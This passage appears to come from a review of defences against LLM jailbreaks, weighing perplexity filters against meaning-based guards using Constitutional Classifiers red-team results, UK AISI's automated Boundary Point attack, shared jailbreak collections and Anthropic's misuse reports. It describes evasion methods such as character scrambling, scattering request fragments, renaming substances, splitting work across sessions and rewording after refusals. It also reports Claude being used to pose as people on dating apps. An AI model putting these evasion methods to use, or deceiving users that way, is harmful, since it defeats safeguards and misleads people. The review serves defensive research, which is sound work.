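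Oblakov and colleagues tested 15 guards on 345 harmful requests in Russian, then altered each request in eight ways, such as swapping characters, inserting symbols or typing with the wrong keyboard layout. Twelve of the guards missed more of the altered requests than of the originals, on average about 25% compared with about 14%. The other three, all versions of Llama Guard, missed fewer of the altered requests but wrongly flagged more innocent text.

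Training a guard on altered text helps, but the guard can still fail if the alteration differs slightly from what it was trained on. An early version of HiveTraceGuard-Pro was trained on Russian typed with the wrong keyboard layout. It still missed 67.5% of harmful requests typed this way in testing, because the test handled six letters differently from the training examples. After the researchers corrected this and rebalanced the examples, the guard missed 12.5%. It also flagged 26.2% of innocent requests typed this way, compared with 1.6% of those in normal Russian.

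Oblakov and colleagues changed the training seven times to reduce these errors. Versions of the guard that caught more disguised harmful text also tended to block more disguised innocent text. They used the same small model throughout, so a larger one might not have this problem.

The alteration the guard missed most often was an informal rewrite of the request, which got through 30.7% of the time. A perplexity filter might not help much with such rewrites if Chen, Gao and colleagues are right that language models can easily predict informal online writing.

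### Whether the two tests cover each other's gaps

Guards seem to need little help detecting optimised strings, the attack that perplexity filters were designed for, because these strings usually leave the harmful request in plain words. One of the attacks that Xin and colleagues tested uses the same random search as PRS, the attack that did best against Boreiko and colleagues' perplexity filter. The attack was not adapted to Llama Guard, which caught 99% or more of its prompts on six of the seven models and 90% on the other.

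A naturalness test could add more against encoded or scrambled requests, where some guards are weak, but it would catch only some disguises. An encoded request would probably get a high perplexity score because it looks random. A drawing made of repeated symbols might get a low score, since Alon and Kamfonas found low scores for rows of exclamation marks. A request split into pieces might also pass, because it can consist of ordinary words and code.

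Nguyen and colleagues propose using a perplexity check only for optimised strings. For the other disguises, they would decode the text, use image recognition to read the drawings, or ask another model to identify the actual request, which is a form of intention analysis. An ordinary detector would then check the result. This seems better than rejecting all strange text, because a programmer who pastes in encoded data could still get an answer. They have not yet built or tested this system.

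An invented example shows how much adding a perplexity filter to a guard might help. Suppose 20 of every 100 attacks use scrambled text and 80 are fluent, and the guard misses 25% of the scrambled ones and 14% of the fluent ones. On its own, the guard lets about 16 through. If the filter catches 90% of the scrambled prompts and no fluent ones, and the two make mistakes independently, about 12 get through. If every attacker then switches to fluent prompts, 14 get through with or without the filter.

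The filter also adds false alarms. If the guard wrongly flags 2% of innocent prompts and the filter flags 0.5%, the combination flags between 2% and 2.5%, depending on how many of those prompts both flag. The extra false alarms may be acceptable on an English-language service where scrambled attacks are common, but not on one with many Finnish users and a limit set for English.

There is little direct evidence on combining defences. Alshaalan and Rodrigues combined a test of form with Llama Guard, but mainly to save computation. Nasr and colleagues report that their attacks still worked against several detectors combined, but they give no separate success rates. Neither study put a perplexity filter and a strong guard on the same system and let an attacker adapt to both. Such an attacker would have to keep the text predictable while hiding its meaning, which might be harder than doing either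 alone. But the fluent prompts that TAP adapted to OpenAI's moderation tool probably met both conditions already.

The combination would be least useful against planted instructions that look like routine office text, since these are natural in form and seem harmless in meaning. Nasr and colleagues did not test one group of defences, in which the agent chooses its actions before it reads any outside material, so planted text can't add new ones. They left this group out because the attack could not have worked in most of the scenarios. These defences suit fewer tasks, but they don't have to recognise suspicious sentences.

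## What human attackers do, in paid tests and in real use

Researchers chose the attacks in most of these experiments, whereas attackers choose their own in real misuse and in paid tests, where a company rewards people for breaking its defence. Not all published accounts describe the wording of the attacks, but in those that do, attackers mostly succeeded by disguising a request in readable language.

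### A guard built from written rules

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has paid people to attack several versions of one defence. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes the first version. Its designers begin with a written list of permitted and forbidden content, which they call a constitution. For chemical weapons, the list permits explanations of high-school chemistry and forbids help with obtaining restricted chemicals.

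A language model without safety training then writes requests and answers that fit the entries on the list. Software creates more examples by translating and paraphrasing these and by adding known jailbreak methods. The guard learns from this artificial data and from a large amount of harmless text. When a new danger appears, the designers can edit the list and generate new examples.

The first version had two separate classifiers, one for the prompt and one for the answer. The answer classifier works while the model is still writing. After each token it estimates the probability that the complete answer will be harmful, and it stops the answer if the estimate passes a limit. Because the system can't undo a stop, the training gradually shifts attention from the latest estimate to the highest one so far:

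$$p_T=(1-\omega)\,\sigma(z_T)+\omega\max_{\tau\le T}\sigma(z_\tau)$$

Here $z_\tau$ is the classifier's score after token τ, σ converts a score into a probability, and ω rises from 0 to 1 during training. If the estimates after three tokens are 0.1, 0.8 and 0.3, then *p* is 0.3 early in training and 0.8 at the end. Training therefore comes to penalise a single confident false alarm on a harmless answer, even if later estimates are low.

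Sharma and colleagues also trained the prompt classifier to block attempts to set up a code with the model. This partly tests the form of the input, but it targets one suspicious use of strange text and can allow other strange text.

### The first paid test

Anthropic was mainly worried about universal jailbreaks, methods that get a model to give detailed answers to nearly every question in a dangerous field. A novice who wanted to build a weapon would need help with many steps and couldn't tell whether the answers were right, so a jailbreak that worked only occasionally would be of limited use.

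The company recruited attackers through HackerOne, a firm that runs reward programmes for finding security flaws. It invited 405 people, about 183 of whom took an active part, and described the system's design to them. They had to get answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and could earn up to $15,000 for a successful method. Sharma and colleagues estimate that the attackers spent about 4,700 hours on the task, with a plausible range of 3,200 to 7,400.

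None of the 113 reports participants submitted answered all ten questions with even half the detail an unprotected model gave. At about the same level of detail as an unprotected model, the best participant got answers to six of the questions across all their reports. If an attacker had a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each step of a weapons project, and the steps were independent, the chance of getting detailed answers to ten steps in a row would be 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%. But an attacker might find some of the missing steps elsewhere.

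Participants tried role-play, encodings, text inside images and requests that grew more harmful over several messages. In the most successful reports, though, they mostly reworded questions to sound harmless or drew out very long answers. The long answers scored well because they touched on many items in the marking scheme. Sharma and colleagues believe that many of these answers were much less useful than their scores suggest, so the attackers' success was partly due to weaknesses in the marking rather than in the guard. A perplexity filter would probably have done little against either method, since neither depends on strange text.

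The version of the guard that succeeded refused about 44% of ordinary traffic to Claude, which no company would accept. An improved version with a list about chemical weapons added only 0.38 percentage points to the refusal rate, or about 19 extra refusals in a sample of 5,000 conversations. These extra refusals were more noticeable on questions about chemistry. The improved version blocked 95% of a set of automatically assembled jailbreaks, compared with 14% for the model's own training, but the paid attackers had not tried to break it.

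Anthropic also held a public challenge with eight levels. HackerOne's *How Anthropic's Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test* reports 339 participants and more than 300,000 chats. Four teams passed every level, one with a universal jailbreak and another with a borderline universal jailbreak.

### Why the guard had to read both sides

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that further testing revealed a weakness in the two-classifier design. Attackers scattered pieces of a forbidden request through a longer, harmless-looking text for the model to reassemble. They also got the model to disguise its answer, for example by giving sensitive substances innocent names. The prompt classifier therefore received only harmless-looking fragments, and the answer classifier received text that appeared to be about something innocent.

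A guard that reads the prompt and the answer together is more likely to identify what the disguised words refer to. It can also catch a scattered request when the model starts to reassemble it. This fits the theoretical work by Glukhov and colleagues, whose strictest result about coded answers applies to a filter that checks only the answer.

Disguising a request also makes the model's answers less accurate, and so less useful to the attacker. Cunningham and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4 on graduate-level science questions under two such attacks. Its accuracy fell from 74.2% to 49% under one and to 32.3% under the other. An attacker who used the second would often get a wrong answer and might not notice. But because the loss differed so much between the two attacks, somebody may find a disguise that reduces accuracy even less.

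Anthropic tested four versions with paid attackers. In the next table, an attack counts as a serious vulnerability if it got the model to answer more than five of eight weapons questions with at least half the detail an unprotected model gives.

| Version | Serious vulnerabilities | Attackers' queries | Vulnerabilities per 100,000 queries | Live traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and answer classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 1.87 | 0.073% |
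| One classifier that reads both | 2 | 226,000 | 0.89 | 0.038% |
| Cheap joint classifier, then a stronger one | 5 | 569,000 | 0.88 | 0.036% |
| Probe inside the model, then a joint classifier | 1 | 198,000 | 0.51 | 0.050% |

Joint reading roughly halved the rate of serious vulnerabilities, but the numbers are small. If the first two versions had been equally weak, chance would still have given the second version two or fewer of the 15 vulnerabilities about a quarter of the time. The evidence is stronger for the three versions that read both sides, which together had 8 vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries. Chance would produce a gap at least that large in their favour only about one time in 20. That comparison is rough because Anthropic changed the questions and the payments between tests.

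The time attackers needed gives some further support. Four attacks on the separate classifiers got answers to all eight questions at half detail, taking an average of 27 hours by the attackers' own count. Only one attack on the first joint classifier did so, and it took 100 hours.

### The final version

Reading both sides raised the cost of running the guard by half, so Cunningham and colleagues looked for a cheaper first check. They settled on a probe, a simple formula applied to the numbers that the model computes internally as it writes. These numbers already exist, so the probe costs almost nothing. It checks all traffic and sends about 5.5% of it to a joint classifier. The system then combines the two scores:

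$$z_{\text{final}}=0.55\,z_{\text{probe}}+0.45\,z_{\text{classifier}}$$

A high score means the exchange looks harmful. If the probe gives 2 and the classifier gives −1, the combined score is 0.65, so a strongly harmful score from the probe can outweigh a mildly harmless one from the classifier. Cunningham and colleagues found that the two made less similar mistakes than a pair of ordinary classifiers did, which is why combining them helped. The same reasoning supports adding a naturalness test to a guard, except that the probe and the classifier were both trained to recognise harm.

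Attackers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final version. They found one serious vulnerability and no method that got answers to all eight questions, even at half detail. This is a strong result, but it doesn't show that the final version is safer than the previous one. At the previous version's rate, attackers would have found about 1.7 vulnerabilities in 198,000 queries, which is hardly different from the one they found.

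The refusal rate of 0.05% is about a third lower than the 0.073% of live traffic that Cunningham and colleagues measured for a version with separate classifiers. Anthropic describes the 0.05% rate as an 87% drop from the original 0.38%. That older figure was the increase in refusals from an earlier guard, on an earlier model, with a list about chemical weapons, so 0.073% is the fairer comparison. A rate of 0.05% is still very low, at 500 refusals per million requests, and some of those refusals may have been correct.

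### Tests by outsiders

Anthropic designed the guard, chose the questions, wrote the marking scheme and paid the attackers. It helped them in some ways, such as by letting them learn in the first test which of their answers had reached half detail and then try again. But payment depended on reaching that level, so they had little reason to look for a stronger attack.

Cunningham and colleagues report in a footnote that experts outside the reward programme found universal jailbreaks for the third version in the table, using automated tools and a lot of effort. The paid attackers had found no jailbreak that gave full detail on every question. A reward programme can therefore miss attacks that a small number of specialists can find.

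Governments also test these systems. Xander Davies, who leads such work at the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), says in *State of Jailbreaks* that his team found several attacks on Constitutional Classifiers and helped to fix them. Joint tests by the UK and US institutes found ciphers, other disguises, universal jailbreaks and automated attacks, and led Anthropic to change the design, according to a summary by the law firm Burges Salmon. Computer Weekly reports that UK AISI has found a way past every system it has tested, but that finding a universal jailbreak now takes its testers several hours instead of minutes.

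In February 2026 UK AISI published *Boundary Point Jailbreaking*, which describes an automated attack that needed no human jailbreak to get past the classifiers. The program uses only whether the guard blocked each attempt to gradually improve a piece of text that goes in front of harmful questions. Against Constitutional Classifiers, the attack took about 660,000 queries and $330. It raised the average score on harmful biology questions from 0% to 25.5%, and to 68% with some extra prompting. It also got past the prompt classifier for OpenAI's GPT-5.

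For now this attack is too difficult for most people. UK AISI took months to develop it, and a researcher at a leading company needed several weeks to reproduce it with the institute's help. The test accounts were also exempt from bans. An ordinary account would probably be suspended long before it reached 660,000 queries. UK AISI therefore recommends looking for suspicious patterns across many requests.

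The attack still matters to the dispute about naturalness because a program wrote the text and had no need to make it readable. A perplexity filter might catch such text even when a meaning-based guard doesn't, but outsiders can't check because UK AISI has withheld the strings that beat the commercial systems. If a perplexity filter were in place, the same program could also learn from the filter's rejections, much as the adaptive searches by Boreiko and colleagues did.

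These results all come from one narrow field, weapons questions. Few people need detailed instructions for making nerve agents, so a guard can block the subject with little harm to ordinary users. In computer security, however, professional testers carry out the same actions as criminals, and only their identity and authorisation distinguish them, as Anthropic explains in its safeguards policy for Claude Fable 5, a later model. A low refusal rate on weapons questions therefore doesn't mean that a guard could do as well in computer security.

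### Jailbreaks that people shared

People in paid tests knew they were taking part in a test. In *Do Anything Now*, Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023) instead studied prompts that people were sharing online. They gathered 15,140 prompts, dating from December 2022 to December 2023, from Reddit, Discord, prompt-sharing websites and public collections. Users had labelled 1,405 of them as jailbreaks.

These jailbreaks averaged 555 tokens, about one and a half times the length of the other prompts. Many were close in meaning to ordinary prompts that ask a chatbot to play a character. They also told the model to ignore its instructions, claimed special privileges or invented a fictional world. They were long because they set out a story or a set of rules, and a perplexity filter would mostly accept such text.

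Of the 803 accounts that shared jailbreak prompts, 28 kept refining them for more than 100 days. After OpenAI updated ChatGPT in November 2023, about 71% of the prompts worked less than 10% of the time. The most effective ones still worked 47.7% of the time, and changing one word in ten raised this to 85.7%. OpenAI's new safeguard seems to have recognised the wording of known jailbreaks better than their purpose, so a small edit in plain English could get a prompt past it.

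This collection is now dated, and it is biased towards readable prompts. GCG appeared only partway through 2023, so few people could have shared optimised strings for much of the period. People also tend to share prompts that others can understand and adapt.

*JAILBREAKSOVERTIME* (Piet, Chow and colleagues, 2025) uses some of the same material to study how jailbreaks change. It covers 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless prompts from February to December 2023. A detector trained on the first month missed 0.2% of jailbreaks at first and 5.5% nine months later. The later prompts were still readable, but attackers had moved on to new stories and wording.

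Retraining the detector every week on its own judgements, without new human labels, cut the share of jailbreaks it missed from 4% to 0.3% at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. This worked because jailbreaks changed slowly. For sudden changes, Piet and colleagues built a second detector that separates the disguise from the harmful question, attaches the disguise to other harmful questions and checks whether a model answers them. The second detector missed more jailbreaks overall but was better at catching unfamiliar ones, including GCG strings.

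That last result slightly favours naturalness tests, which can catch optimised strings without having been trained on any. But the second detector also covers new attacks in plain English, which a perplexity filter can't do.

This collection does not prove that real attackers write fluently, because Piet and colleagues deliberately left out optimised strings. Their reasons were that such strings are less common, more expensive and need more expertise, which is plausible but not something they measured in the collection. They also had to simulate the daily flow of many jailbreaks from votes on a website, because privacy rules prevented access to companies' real traffic.

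### Misuse that Anthropic caught

Companies can see that traffic, and Anthropic has published two large reports on misuse. The first, *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026), analyses 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious computer activity between March 2025 and March 2026. About 67% had used Claude to develop malware, and 80% had misused Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool.

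The study doesn't describe how these people worded their requests. It reports that 64.7% of them used "obfuscated files or information", a standard category for hiding malicious software from security programs, so the figure isn't evidence about disguised prompts. Guru and colleagues also chose these accounts because they had enough detail to classify, so the prompts might not have been typical even if the study had described them in full.

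If most of these attackers work through a programming tool, a filter would have to classify prompts full of code. Perplexity filters raise many false alarms on code, and an attacker's code may look no more unusual than anyone else's.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) gives more information about how attackers word their requests. It covers cases from December 2025 to August 2026 that the company chose because they were notable. Most of the computer-crime cases still don't describe the wording. For example, Anthropic describes in detail how a Russian espionage group rebuilt its malware whenever security software detected it, but not how the group phrased its requests.

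In several other cases, attackers broke a project into harmless-looking pieces. An Iranian building spying tools divided the work into ordinary web-development requests. Claude refused nine out of ten of this person's openly malicious requests, but did less well when the person split the work across later, smaller sessions. A group in Yemen developing guided rockets hid the purpose of its software and spread the work over many sessions. Claude's safeguards blocked many of the group's requests, but not all.

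Others reworded a request after a refusal. The operators of an election-manipulation service aimed at Malaysia negotiated cleaner wording when Claude objected. A Russian-run radio operation in the Central African Republic was using Claude to score its staff's articles for political loyalty. When Claude flagged this, the operator gave the criteria neutral names and carried on.

Sometimes attackers had little to disguise. A procurement manager in Moscow used Claude to help get round export controls, with requests for price quotes, tender documents and lists of suppliers that Anthropic says each seemed mundane. A Chinese studio ran dating apps on which Claude posed as thousands of people and talked to at least 25,000 users. Its standing instructions looked like those of an ordinary role-play service, and no single conversation revealed the deception or the scheme to make money from it.

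A naturalness test would not have helped against requests like these. A meaning-based guard would also struggle, because each request was innocent or close to it, and so would a filter that judged answers one at a time. Glukhov and colleagues had predicted this problem, in which permitted pieces add up to a forbidden whole. To notice it, a company has to connect requests across sessions and accounts.

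The biology cases show how hard it is to infer intent. One researcher asked Claude to keep the identity of certain toxins vague in progress reports. The stated aims were largely medical, but the same work could have served a weapons programme. Anthropic doesn't claim that the scientist meant any harm. It concludes that a classifier can't reliably recognise intent in such technical fields, and wants to offer the most advanced biological help only to users it has verified. This defence also depends on judging intent, but it uses people's identity instead of their wording.

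Anthropic did find one large, systematic search for effective prompts. An AI company trying to copy Claude's abilities sent more than 12,000 requests, each with a different technique to get Claude to reveal its private reasoning, then used the successful ones on a larger scale. Anthropic doesn't describe each technique, but another group got the reasoning by asking Claude to "translate" it into various languages. So attackers with money and patience do automate their search for prompts in practice.

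### Perplexity checks in current products

At least one well-known product still offers perplexity checks. The documentation for NeMo Guardrails, NVIDIA's library of safety checks, includes the two described earlier, and chatbot developers who use the library can choose either one. The documentation doesn't include figures on how many do, or on how many attacks the checks stop in practice.

Shen and colleagues found in 2023 that NeMo Guardrails lowered the average success rate of shared jailbreaks by only 1.9 percentage points, while OpenAI's moderation tool lowered it by 9.1 points. The NeMo figure is for the library as they used it, so it doesn't show how well the perplexity check works.

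Leading AI companies describe different designs. Anthropic's final system consists of the probe and the joint classifier, with no perplexity check. According to Cunningham and colleagues, OpenAI's system for biology first uses a fast classifier to recognise the topic, then passes relevant conversations to one that uses more compute. Both systems assess content. But companies have good reason to keep some defences secret, and Sharma and colleagues say they left out details for security, so a company could be running a perplexity filter without mentioning it.

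### Misuse that nobody records

Records of misuse contain only what somebody noticed, and this can distort the apparent share of each kind of attack. Suppose a fraction *s* of all misuse involves strange strings, and investigators notice and report strange attempts with probability $d_s$ and fluent ones with probability $d_f$. The share of strange strings in the published record will be

$$\frac{s\,d_s}{s\,d_s+(1-s)\,d_f}$$

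If *s*, the share of attempts that use gibberish, is 20%, and investigators report 60% of those attempts because they attract attention but only 10% of fluent ones, gibberish will make up 60% of the record. But if an automatic filter blocks gibberish and nobody looks into it, investigators might report only 1% of those attempts, and its share of the record falls to about 2%. So gibberish could be scarce in misuse reports because attackers don't use it, or because simple defences already stop it.

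The most skilful attackers may also be missing from the record. Anthropic notes that openly malicious requests are often a sign of an unsophisticated user, while more capable users keep each conversation plausible. If some of them never arouse suspicion, the record understates how much misuse uses fluent prompts.

A company's records also cover only its own service. One platform that resold access to Claude used more permissive models for the biology prompts that Claude would refuse. Someone who runs an open model on their own computer leaves no record with any company.

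A company could learn more by drawing a random sample of its traffic, including requests its filters blocked, and having people label both the harm and the wording. This would miss harm that is visible only across many conversations, but it would directly estimate how many attacks a naturalness test catches that other defences miss. Neither of Anthropic's reports contains such an estimate.
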